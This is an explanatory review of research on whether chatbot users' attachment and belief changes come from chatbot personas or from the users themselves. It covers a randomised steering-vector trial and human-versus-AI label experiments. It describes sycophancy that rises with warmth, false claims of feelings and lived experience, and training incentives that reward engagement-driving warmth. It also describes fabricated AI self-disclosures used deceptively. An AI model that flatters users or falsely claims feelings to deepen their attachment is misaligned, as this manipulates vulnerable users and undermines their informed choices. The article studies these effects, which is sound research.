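# Telling manipulation by chatbots apart from what users bring: how researchers study attachment and belief change

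## The question, its terms and what an answer would have to show

Many people now use chatbots for company as well as for practical tasks. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent conversation. Some users grow attached to the chatbots, and some change their beliefs over long conversations. Researchers want to know whether these changes come from the chatbot's behavior, the needs and expectations users bring, or a combination of the two. The answer matters in practice because developers can change how a chatbot behaves but not what a user's life was like before using it.

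In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (2026), Tait tells the story of Vera (a pseudonym), an unemployed 44-year-old woman from Massachusetts. Vera began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. She found Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, personable and intuitive. In November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude named Theodore said they loved each other. She had not set out to find a companion, and told Tait that "it just kind of happened."

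Suppose that a user with a history like this was lonely at the start, and that the chatbot was warm from the first day. Perhaps the chatbot's warmth produced the bond, and a cooler chatbot would have counted her calories without a romance developing. Perhaps she would have bonded with almost anything that answered her. Or perhaps the bond required both her loneliness and the chatbot's warmth. All three accounts fit her chat history equally well, because they differ over what would have happened with another chatbot, or with another user and the same chatbot, and the history records only what did happen.

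### Attachment

In most research on chatbots, attachment means a felt bond, which researchers measure by signs such as sadness at parting, reliance on the chatbot and a wish for further contact. Clinical psychologists use a stricter definition from attachment theory, in which a bond has to serve four functions. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, lists them: the person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress (a safe haven), draws enough security from it to explore (a secure base), and suffers on separation.

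Dolan reports on a late-2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Its lead researchers, Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, work at universities in Turkey and Hungary, and their team checked what 12 studies of robots and chatbots had actually measured. The team concluded that people do form connections that matter to them, but that the studies do not show attachment in the strict sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. To show addiction, a researcher would need signs of lost control, of chatbot use crowding out the rest of life, or of people carrying on despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance is none of these. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika, a companion app. Ninety per cent reported loneliness, and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These figures are evidence of comfort, which relates to at most one of the four functions.

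The review's set of studies is not exhaustive, two of the 12 were preprints, and the records of the team's original database search did not survive. The review shows a gap in the evidence, which does not mean that the bonds are something less than attachment.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School reaches the opposite conclusion. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises his working paper of May 2026, which argues that users of AI companions show signs of all four functions. In one study, 14 Replika users had worked the app into their routines, at lunch or before bed. In another, Replika users rated themselves closer to the companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below the people in their lives. The bedtime routines are decent evidence that users want to stay close to the app, though the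 sample is small, but they are weak evidence that it serves as a secure base. The comparison between Replika and the assistant is ambiguous in the same way as Vera's story, because the app may create closeness or people who want closeness may choose it.

Part of the disagreement is over terms. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, covered 51 publications and found that "attachment", "reliance" and "dependence" refer to different processes. Borrowing a questionnaire from attachment theory does not settle which term applies. Neuroscience News noted of one study that did so that the framework may apply to how people interact with AI without showing that they form genuine emotional attachments to it. Researchers can still ask what caused a user's sadness at parting, whether or not a clinician would call the bond attachment.

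### What the user brings, and what the chatbot brings

A disposition is a trait or state that the user had before the conversation, such as loneliness, anxious attachment or trust in AI. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings or consciousness, to something that is not human; psychologists have a three-factor theory of when people do it. User projection is narrower and means crediting the chatbot with feelings, intentions or a relationship because of the user's own needs, expectations or beliefs. People can easily anthropomorphize a chatbot without projecting. For example, a chatbot that writes "I missed you" may lead someone with little need for company to think it has feelings, so a user's belief in those feelings is not by itself evidence of projection.

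The first recorded case of projection onto a chatbot is sixty years old. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that searched each typed sentence for a keyword and rearranged the words into a reply. Such a program can turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" by finding "I am" and copying the words after it. People nonetheless wanted to be alone with the program to confide in it, according to the title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Weizenbaum observed that users credited the program with background knowledge and insight, and he called these attributions "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

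ELIZA is strong evidence that users can bring a great deal to a conversation with a chatbot, but its designer contributed too. Weizenbaum gave the program a psychotherapist's manner because a therapist can ask about boats without seeming ignorant of them, and he found that it performed best when users were told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. His paper reports no comparison with a program that had a different manner, so it remains unclear how much this framing mattered.

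Present-day chatbots have a persona, the style and character they show, which developers set by training, by written instructions (a prompt) or by directly changing the model's internal activations. A persona may include relationship-seeking behaviour, which builds a bond through simulated emotion, self-disclosure or signs of personal investment in the user. It may also include sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mentions an earlier review of 37 studies that named anthropomorphism, emotional projection and design features together as important factors in bonds with companion chatbots. That finding does not show what effect each factor has without the others.

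### Manipulation, and why warmth alone does not qualify

Manipulation is influence that works by covert, deceptive or pressuring means rather than by giving reasons. Authors disagree on what else the definition should require, and the law has its own definitions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It does not combine them into a single test, because each has problems.

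An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. A researcher can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram of the system's actions, the things they affect and the reward, then checking whether any path from action to reward runs through the user. For example, if a developer rewards a chatbot for long conversations and attached users talk for longer, a path runs from warm replies through attachment to reward. The chatbot may still not have learned to exploit that path, because training may have been too short or the data too limited. Manipulation can also arise without such a path, because a language model can pick up manipulative phrasing by imitating novels and web pages that contain it.

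Intent is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this doesn't imply the system has a mind. One promising test is to change the consequences of a system's behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes too. If a chatbot became warmer where warmth kept users online and cooler where coolness did, it would be reasonable to describe it as planning. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure such planning, or on how much of it would be enough to show intent.

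Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They think manipulation probably requires it. On their account, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) raises guilt trips as a good objection. A person who says "after all I have done for you" hides very little but is still being manipulative. Covertness is therefore a useful proxy that sometimes fails. It also matters what is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user does not know about. A user may see that a chatbot is affectionate without knowing that its developer rewarded affection because it keeps people online.

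The remaining term is harm. Carroll and colleagues quote a definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition requires comparing her with how she would have turned out without the chatbot's influence. Comparing her with how she was before the conversation is misleading, because people change anyway and many changes do them good. Even with the right comparison, someone has to judge which changes are bad, and people disagree about that when it comes to beliefs and preferences.

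Warmth alone does not make a chatbot manipulative. The user can see the warmth, may have asked for it, and may be better off for it. Any commercial incentive behind it is a reason to look for manipulation but does not prove it. Warmth begins to qualify as manipulation when it comes with something else, such as a concealed purpose, a false claim to have feelings, or pressure on a user who wants to leave. The claim that a chatbot caused a user's attachment is therefore separate from the claim that it manipulated the user, since a completely honest, friendly persona could cause a great deal of attachment.

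### Treatment effects, moderators and mediators

The definition of harm calls for a comparison that statisticians call a treatment effect, which is the difference between what happens to people under one condition and what would have happened to the same people under another. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person. Vera talked to a warm chatbot in 2025, so researchers can't observe what would have happened to her that year with a neutral one.

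Randomisation avoids this problem for groups. Researchers assign the warm or neutral persona at random, so both groups contain roughly equal proportions of lonely people, sceptics and heavy users. With enough people, any later difference in average attachment between the groups must come from the persona or from chance, and statisticians can estimate the effect of chance. When users choose for themselves, the groups may differ from the start. Lonely people may seek out warm chatbots, and heavy use may in turn make people lonelier. The scoping review on mental health harms cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links between chatbot use and loneliness in both directions.

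Researchers can randomly assign the persona a chatbot uses, but not whether a user had a lonely childhood. They measure users' dispositions instead, and treat each one as a moderator or a mediator in the analysis. A moderator is a user characteristic that makes a treatment effect larger or smaller. A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect, as when loneliness leads people to see a chatbot as a person, and seeing it that way leads to attachment.

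In a survey described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, participants filled in questionnaires on attachment anxiety (fear of rejection and a desire for closeness), their emotional bond with the AI they used, their tendency to see human traits in nonhuman things ("I think AI is alive" was one item) and problematic use, such as failed attempts to cut back. Dolan writes that anxious participants reported more problematic use, both directly and alongside a stronger bond, particularly if they tended to see the AI as humanlike. The bond looks like a mediator, and seeing the AI as humanlike looks like a moderator. But the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to anything, and months of heavy use could just as well have deepened the bond and led to much the same questionnaire results.

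Some researchers replace human participants with a simulated user, a language model or script that plays the user's part. They can then hold the user's lines steady while they vary the chatbot. This shows them how the chatbot behaves, but not how it affects people, such as whether it relieves their loneliness.

### An invented example: why the credit cannot always be divided

The following figures are for an invented experiment with two personas and two groups of users, one with a low need for company and one with a high need. Each figure is an attachment score after a month. Everyone in the same cell has the same score, to keep the arithmetic simple.

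| | Neutral persona | Warm persona |
|---|---|---|
| Low-need users | 20 | 26 |
| High-need users | 40 | 60 |

Attachment is 40 points higher for a high-need user with a warm chatbot than for a low-need user with a neutral one. Changing only the persona, for a low-need user, adds 6 points. Changing only the need, with a neutral persona, adds 20. The remaining 14 points appear only when high need and a warm persona are combined, so neither factor alone accounts for them. Splitting those 14 points equally would credit 13 points in total to the persona and 27 to the need, but nothing in the data supports choosing that rule over another.

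The persona's treatment effect is 6 points on low-need users and 20 on high-need users, so need is a moderator. If the two groups are equally common, the average effect is 13 points. Now suppose the users in the same table choose their own chatbot instead of being randomised, and 80 per cent of high-need users choose the warm one while 80 per cent of low-need users choose the neutral one. The warm chatbot's users then average about 53 points and the neutral one's 24. Simply comparing these averages would overestimate the persona's average effect at 29 points, more than twice its real size.

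Instead, studies often report the share of the variance that a factor "explains". Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean, so it measures how widely they spread. With the four cells equally common, the overall mean is 36.5 and the variance is 236.75. Users of the neutral persona average 30 and users of the warm one 43, each 6.5 points from the overall mean. Persona therefore explains 6.5 squared, or 42.25, of the 236.75, which is about 18 per cent. Need explains about 77 per cent and the combination about 5 per cent, although the combination's effect is 14 points.

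Persona's share of the differences in attachment depends on how many products are warm, so a small share doesn't show that attachment is mostly the users' doing. If nine products in ten were warm, persona's share would fall to about 5 per cent, with every score in the table unchanged. If all of them were warm, it would fall to zero, because a factor that is the same for everyone can't explain differences between people. A neutral persona would still lower the attachment of high-need users by 20 points. A survey of a market in which every companion app is affectionate could therefore find that loneliness explains all the differences in attachment and design explains none, even though changing the design would have the most effect in that market.

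The argument comes from genetics. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the biologist Richard Lewontin argued against the belief that a trait's heritability, the share of its variation associated with genetic differences, shows how little a change of environment could do. He pointed out that a trait can have a heritability of 100 per cent in one population and a simple environmental change can still alter it completely; otherwise nobody could treat inborn errors of metabolism. The share depends on which genes and which environments are common at the time. It may even mislead about how the total variance would change. In the invented example, making every product warm removes one source of variation but raises the total variance from about 237 to 289, because warmth widens the gap between the two sorts of user.

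Lewontin traced the confusion to people treating two questions as one. An investigator can find out which of several mutually exclusive causes produced an effect, but when causes act jointly, asking how much each contributed may make no sense. If two men lay bricks, counting the bricks each has laid is a fair way to divide the credit for the wall. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, their shares can't be worked out by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. The facts determine whether "Was it the chatbot or the user?" is a question about causes that exclude each other, as its wording suggests. Had the high-need users of the warm persona scored 46, the persona would have added 6 points for everybody, and it would have been fair to credit it with 6 and need with 20. Lewontin accepted that effects can add up in this way, but objected to assuming in advance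 that they do.

*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that nobody can say how much each factor contributed in a single case. It also allows that one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation across a population, but argues that analysis of variance is a bad way to measure this. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples do not clearly distinguish an effect from a measurable factor. The same objection applies to chatbots. The 20-point gap between high-need and low-need users of the neutral persona is a difference between two groups of people, and it does not show whether loneliness, anxiety or something that merely accompanies them caused it.

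Lewontin wanted to replace shares with a table of the outcomes that go with each combination of causes, which geneticists call a norm of reaction. The four cells above form a very small one. To answer the question for attachment and belief change, researchers would have to fill in such a table, showing how users with different dispositions fare under different personas. They would have to assign the personas at random and measure the dispositions beforehand. Vera's own missing cell will stay empty, but researchers have begun to fill that cell for groups of people like her.

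## Changing the chatbot's persona by lot: a four-week trial with about 2,000 people

In spring 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) randomly set how much a chatbot would act like a friend toward each of about 2,000 British adults, who talked to it every weekday for four weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that the warmer chatbots left people sadder to say goodbye, more likely to see the AI as a friend and slightly more likely to think that AI is conscious. Because chance decided who got which persona, loneliness or a trusting nature cannot account for these differences.

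Experiments like this need human participants because researchers can't tell how much a chatbot influences people from its replies alone. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* points out that the effect depends on who the user is and what they already thought. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that the institute ran dozens of empirical studies in two years, with over 80,000 participants. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had also already run a month-long trial with 981 people, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The Oxford and AISI team's trial was new in how it controlled the persona.

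### How a steering vector sets the persona

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one by a long list of numbers, called its activations. The model's layers revise these numbers in turn. Some traits of the model's replies correspond to a direction in this space of numbers. Researchers can strengthen such a trait by adding the right list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations, or weaken it by subtracting the vector.

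To find the vector for relationship-seeking behaviour, Kirk and colleagues first had three language models write thousands of test conversations. Each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. The relationship-seeking replies contained simulated emotion, self-disclosure, humour and claims of lived experience.

They then trained the vector on 15,896 such pairs. Write *h* for the activations at one layer, *v* for the vector and *d* for a number that is +1 or −1 at random. For each pair, the training procedure computes

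*d* × { log [P(warm reply | *h* + *dv*) / P(warm reply | *h*)] − log [P(cool reply | *h* + *dv*) / P(cool reply | *h*)] }

and adjusts *v* to make this quantity large. Suppose that adding the vector triples the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cool one. The quantity is then log 3 − log ½, or about 1.8. When *d* is −1, the procedure rewards the opposite change, so the finished vector works in both directions.

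In the trial, the researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights are public. At layer 31, they added the vector multiplied by a number λ (lambda), so that *h* became *h* + λ*v*. In a toy model with three activations, (0.2, −1.0, 0.7), a vector of (0.4, 0.1, −0.2) and a λ of 0.5 would give (0.4, −0.95, 0.6). The chatbot was warmest and most sociable at λ = +1, cold and formal at −1, and unmodified at 0. This let the researchers set warmth in doses, as pharmacologists do with a drug.

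A prompt would have been simpler, but users can override one. If the prompt asks for warmth and the user later writes "act more like a tool", the model often follows the later instruction. With steering, the software adds a vector to the activations of every token, whatever the user has typed. Kirk and colleagues compared the two methods in simulated conversations where the user demanded a change of style halfway through. Requests for less warmth lowered the scores of prompted chatbots by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, nearly erasing the persona, but changed the steered model's score by less than 0.25 points.

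That test used λ of +1.5 and −1.5, stronger doses than any in the trial, so it does not show that the milder ones held equally well. Unsteered Llama shifted as easily as the prompted models, by 4.2 points. Participants at λ = 0 could therefore partly choose their chatbot's persona, so the main comparisons leave that group out. They set the average of the two warm doses (0.5 and 1) against the average of the two cool ones (−0.5 and −1).

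Before the trial, 297 people rated sample conversations. Their warmth ratings rose linearly with λ, while their coherence ratings showed no significant trend. Within the trial's range, the model's scores on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics also stayed close to those of unsteered Llama. Sycophancy, however, rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at +1.5. The warm chatbots were therefore very probably more flattering as well as more friendly, and the trial measures the combined effect.

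### Who talked to what

The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the census on age, gender and race. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the final session. Dropout rates were similar across the chatbots; if they had differed, the groups might no longer have been comparable. Another 1,506 people joined a second study, where they talked to a chatbot in one session and answered more questions about a month later.

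The trial randomly assigned each participant a value of λ, a subject for the conversations, and a chatbot with or without memory. Half discussed their emotional and personal lives, choosing from 25 topics such as health, career and relationships. The other half debated British policy with a chatbot instructed to argue for each proposal. Chatbots with memory received another model's summaries of the earlier conversations.

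Randomising the conversation topic is useful beyond the paper's own purposes. Users normally decide whether to tell a chatbot about a divorce or about railway funding, and lonely people may decide differently from others. Because Kirk and colleagues assigned the topic, they could test its effect separately from the user's choice.

After each five-to-ten-minute conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. For the main measure, which the paper calls separation distress, they rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. All answers in the table below are on scales from 0 to 100.

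| | Warm rather than cool persona | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.04 | +1.90 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort in disclosing personal matters | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 | +7.37 |

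The persona affected every one of these measures. Its effect was largest on how people saw the chatbot and smallest on what they did with it. Reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems between sessions with acting on the AI's advice, depended three times as much on the subject of conversation as on the persona. This makes it hard to attribute attachment entirely to either the chatbot or the user, because a person who brings personal troubles to a rather cold chatbot may come to rely on it more than a person who debates policy with a charming one.

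The averages also don't show how the effect was spread across people. A difference of 6 points could mean that everybody felt slightly sadder, or that one person in ten felt 60 points sadder and the rest felt no sadder.

### More warmth was not always stronger

Attachment was highest near λ = 0.5, the moderately warm setting, as were engagement, seeing the AI as a friend and the wish for future AI companionship. At λ = 1 the chatbot was less appealing and produced less attachment. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost but not quite human. They suggest that heavy emotional display and claims of lived experience make people suspicious when they come from a machine. The trial did not test this explanation against others, though the calibration study makes it unlikely that the warmest model simply wrote badly.

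Because the trial tested only five doses, the true peak could lie some way above or below 0.5. The table's figures for a warm persona average the results from a dose near the peak and a dose beyond it, so they probably understate the effect of a moderately warm chatbot.

The models that companies sell are also moderately warm. The team gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.27, between ordinary Llama and the dose with the greatest effect on people. This match relies on GPT-4.1's judgement of single replies, and nobody in the trial talked to those 100 models. If it is roughly right, making a typical 2025 model somewhat warmer would have moved it towards the dose with the greatest effect.

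### Liking the chatbot less and missing it more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may no longer enjoy the machines and still be unable to stay away. Kirk and colleagues looked for such a split, using ratings of likeability and engagement as proxies for liking and separation distress as a proxy for wanting.

After the first session, participants rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cool ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19 points a session. A little more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cool chatbots more engaging. On average, participants never rated the warm chatbots more helpful than the cool ones.

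Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all the personas, and faster with warmer ones. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, and this decline was steeper with the warm chatbots. In relationships between people, by contrast, mutual understanding often grows as excitement fades.

The split is real but smaller than the comparison with addiction suggests. Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, and people can be sad that something is ending without craving more of it. The reliance question about wishing to talk between sessions is a closer measure of wanting, and the persona had a small effect on reliance. However, people who had used a warm chatbot reported a greater intention to seek AI companionship in future, after the researchers adjusted for their intentions at the start.

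The team also sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their distress at parting from it rose or fell. Both rose for 44.8 per cent of participants and fell for 19.1 per cent. Another 12.7 per cent came to like the chatbot more without becoming more distressed at parting. About 23 per cent liked it less but became more distressed, a worrying combination that the paper calls a dependency profile.

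One measure of the persona's effect is the "number needed to harm", which is how many people must be exposed for one more of them to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between two groups. It was about 20 for warm chatbots compared with cool ones, and about 12 for warm chatbots with emotional topics compared with cool chatbots with politics. Together with the paper's odds ratio, the first figure implies that roughly 21 per cent of people with cool chatbots fitted the profile, compared with 26 per cent of those with warm ones. Most people who fitted it with a warm chatbot would therefore probably have fitted it with a cool one too.

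"Dependency" is a strong name for this pattern. The sorting depends only on whether each line slopes up or down, so even a very slight fall in liking counts. The analysis was also exploratory. None of the questions covered loss of control or chatbot use displacing other parts of life, the signs that the review Dolan described would require for an addiction. The profile may mark an early stage of something serious, or people who were bored by week four and slightly sorry that the study was ending.

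The chatbot's persona made no detectable difference to participants' depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact or general wellbeing over the month. The estimated effect on emotional health was −0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, which is narrow enough to rule out any large average benefit or harm within a month. Users of warm chatbots did feel slightly more cheerful after each conversation than users of cool ones, by 2.89 points, but this effect faded over the sessions. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed political ones, by 0.09 standard deviations.

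### Staying to say goodbye

People may answer questionnaires the way they think researchers want, so the team also tested behaviour. At the end of the last session, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could leave at once or stay to say goodbye to their chatbot. Their pay was the same either way, so staying took up their time without earning them more.

Forty-four per cent of participants stayed to say goodbye to the chatbot. They had reported much more separation distress than those who left without doing so (65.6 points against 35.9), which supports the idea that the questionnaire measured something real. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between warm and cool chatbots in how many people said goodbye. The rate was highest with moderately warm chatbots but rose again with the coldest, which offset the difference when the rates were averaged.

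Kirk and colleagues suspect that users of the coldest chatbot were curious to see how it would handle a farewell. They note that 15.8 per cent of those users felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent of users of the other chatbots. The explanation is plausible, but it means that people can say goodbye out of curiosity or good manners as well as attachment. The behavioural evidence for an effect of persona is therefore weaker than the questionnaire evidence, and it depends on the shape of the curve.

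After a single session, 28.0 per cent of people said goodbye. Attachment formed over a month of conversation may not explain the 16-point difference between the groups, because the researchers did not assign people at random to a month or a single session. Both groups came from the same pool, but those who signed up for 20 sessions may have been keener on chatbots from the start. The same doubt applies to the paper's finding that a month of political conversations was better for emotional health than a single session. Comparisons of warm and cool personas are sound in both studies, because the researchers assigned personas at random within each.

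### The attachment that remained with cold chatbots

Users of the cool chatbots also became attached. Across the whole trial, average scores for distress, reliance and feeling understood were between 41.9 and 49.5, and the persona changed distress by only 6 points. Distress also rose week by week in every group. The 6 points measure only the effect of the persona, so this result doesn't establish that users brought the other 40 or so points themselves.

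That subtraction is wrong for several reasons. The scale ran from disagreement to agreement, so a score of 45 means that the average person leaned slightly towards denying any sadness, not that they had 45 units of attachment. Nobody knows how the same people would have answered about another daily activity, such as a crossword, after a month. The participants' routine, wage and sense of contributing to research also ended on the same day as the conversations.

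Most importantly, even the cold chatbot, at λ = −1, answered at once, kept to the subject and attended to whatever the participant wrote. Developers built in these features, but every group's chatbot had them, so comparing the groups cannot reveal their effect. Part of what remains with cold chatbots may come from users' needs, part from features that all chatbots share, and part from the two together. To separate these sources, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use no chatbot or to do another daily task, such as keeping a diary, which this trial did not do.

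### Which users were more attached

The pre-trial questionnaires measured participants' dispositions directly. Heavy users of AI reported 11.4 points more separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, and scored 19.9 points higher on inclination to seek AI companionship in future. Religious participants reported 6.4 points more distress than secular ones. Prior attitude mattered most, with people who already approved of warm, sociable AI often scoring more than 15 points higher than sceptics across the measures.

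Participants with poorer social health found the chatbots less engaging than others did, but they expressed more interest in future AI companionship.

Some of these gaps are larger than the persona's effect, but they don't show that dispositions matter more, because the researchers did not assign people to be heavy users or enthusiasts. Enthusiasm may lead to attachment, or earlier experience with a warm chatbot may have produced both. A third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. The size of each gap also depends on which groups the researchers compare, since the extremes of AI use are further apart than moderately warm and moderately cool personas.

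Kirk and colleagues tested whether the chatbot's features affected some users more than others, such as whether warmth had a larger effect on heavy or lonely users. This is the important test of whether the effects require both a certain kind of user and a certain kind of chatbot. None of the 104 results was significant after the team corrected for running so many tests. Susceptible people were more attached to every sort of chatbot, but the team found no sign that they reacted more strongly to companion-like features.

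If so, the effects of persona and disposition simply add up, as they would in the invented table with 46 in place of 60. But the trial is too weak to establish this. The tests compared people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics, about a fifth of the sample, with everyone else, including many who had one of the two. They then divided the sample further by trait. Detecting a difference between two effects takes far more people than detecting one effect, and the main effects here were modest, so a moderate interaction could easily have gone undetected. The sample also represented the general population, so it would have contained few people in acute distress, for whom a warm chatbot might matter most.

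### Warmth, false claims and manipulation

The trial shows that relationship-seeking behaviour causes some attachment, but not that the chatbots manipulated anyone. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and could see how friendly it was, and the researchers, not the model, had set its manner. Ninety-three per cent said afterwards they had enjoyed the study.

Two parts of the persona, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, come closer to manipulation. The steering vector raised and lowered these together with humour and warmth, so the results don't show whether an honest but friendly chatbot would have had the same effect. Developers would want to know, because they could remove the false claims without making the chatbot cold.

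The findings point to an incentive of the kind that Carroll and colleagues describe. Companies commonly train models on people's preferences in brief, single conversations, and warm chatbots had their greatest advantage in the first session. Kirk and colleagues argue that this sort of training will select for warmth that users value less a month later. Their data support the premise about first impressions, but don't establish whether such training explains the trend across the 100 models, since companies may also have chosen warmth on purpose.

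The participants also did tasks in which the AI tried to change their minds on moral dilemmas or persuade them to give part of a bonus to charity. The researchers left those results for a separate paper, so this one shows that a warm persona affects what people believe about AI, but does not show whether it makes them easier to persuade about anything else.

### Beliefs about AI, and a memory that did not exist

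After a month, users of warm chatbots rated AI assistants in general, not only the one they had used, 11.01 points higher on how conscious the assistants seem. The difference was 4.93 points on whether AI really is conscious and can have feelings, though most participants still thought that it is not. The persona made no detectable difference among people who had a single session and answered the same questions a month later, either because one conversation is too little or because its effect had worn off.

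A smaller result is more directly relevant to telling projection from design. Each week participants rated how far the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations. Chatbots with memory scored 83.6 per cent and those without scored 33.0 per cent. Real memory had little effect on attachment. Participants also rated warm chatbots as more personalised than cool ones, by 8.93 points, even when the chatbot had no record of them.

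In those cases the user supplied the memory. A researcher who interviewed such a person and found no stored conversations might well classify the belief as projection. But the belief was partly an effect of the persona. Personas were assigned by lot, and equally needy people with colder chatbots held the belief less strongly, so the users' needs can't have been the whole cause. Something in the warm replies, perhaps a familiar tone or a show of interest, led people to think the chatbot knew things about them that it didn't.

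Warmth may increase attachment by encouraging beliefs like this. A person who thinks the chatbot is a friend who remembers them has more to miss on the last day. The trial cannot settle this, because every change in λ altered both the chatbot's words and the user's beliefs about it at once.

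## Changing what users believe about their partner: human and AI labels

Researchers can separate the effect of a chatbot's words from the effect of what users believe about it by keeping the replies the same and changing only the stated author. If one group thinks a person wrote the replies and another thinks a machine did, any difference in how close the groups feel to the writer must come from that belief or from chance. If researchers also vary the true author at random, they can measure the effect of the words in the same experiment.

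### The same answers under two labels

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran two such experiments with 492 students in Germany for *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They used a written version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Some participants had small talk, while others had "deep talk", with questions such as what their most treasured memory was or what they valued most in a friendship.

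Participants read answers written in advance rather than chatting with a live partner. Six students had written the human answers in a laboratory. PaLM 2, a Google language model, had written the AI answers after a one-sentence prompt to invent six students and reply as them. The software sometimes added a short delay, as if the partner were still typing. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing from nine pictures of two circles, which overlapped more in each picture.

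In the first experiment, the researchers told all 322 participants that their partner was human. After deep talk, people who had read the AI's answers felt closer to their partner than people who had read the students' answers (4.48 against 3.85, or about a third of a standard deviation). After small talk, people who had read the students' answers felt closer (4.33 against 3.82), but that difference could be due to chance.

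The second experiment used only deep talk and varied the label as well as the author. It had 334 participants, 164 of them carried over from the first experiment. Closeness averaged 4.17 under the human label and 3.72 under the AI label, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The right-hand column below gives approximate figures derived from the paper's averages for each label and author.

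| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| AI answers | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

The paper's full title adds "but only when labelled as human", a claim that depends on comparing the AI's lead under the two labels. The lead disappears under the AI label, which seems to support the claim, but the difference between the two leads was not statistically significant (a little under 0.6 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 either way). The AI label may have removed the AI's advantage, or it may have lowered closeness by the same amount whoever wrote the answers.

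The experiments therefore indicate that the words themselves affect closeness, at least in deep conversations where people think their partner is human, and that the reader's belief about the author also affects it. The table suggests that this belief changes how much the words matter, but a larger experiment would have to confirm that.

### Why the AI's answers brought people closer

Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the AI did better because it disclosed more. They measured this with a program that counts words about the self, emotions and social life. The AI's deep-talk answers scored 38.0 and the students' answers 32.3, and participants felt somewhat closer to partners with higher scores.

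This is weak evidence that self-disclosure was the mediator. The study had only twelve sets of deep-talk answers, and high self-disclosure scores largely coincided with AI authorship. Any other trait the AI's answers shared, such as a more polished style, would also have correlated with closeness. A better test would randomly assign people to more and less revealing versions of the same answers.

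The AI's disclosures were also made up, because PaLM 2 has no treasured memories. Participants who read them under the human label were deceived about who wrote them and whether the life they described was real. The researchers told participants the truth after the study, but a company or fraudster who used the same deception for gain would be manipulating people under nearly any definition.

### A label changes expectations, not dispositions

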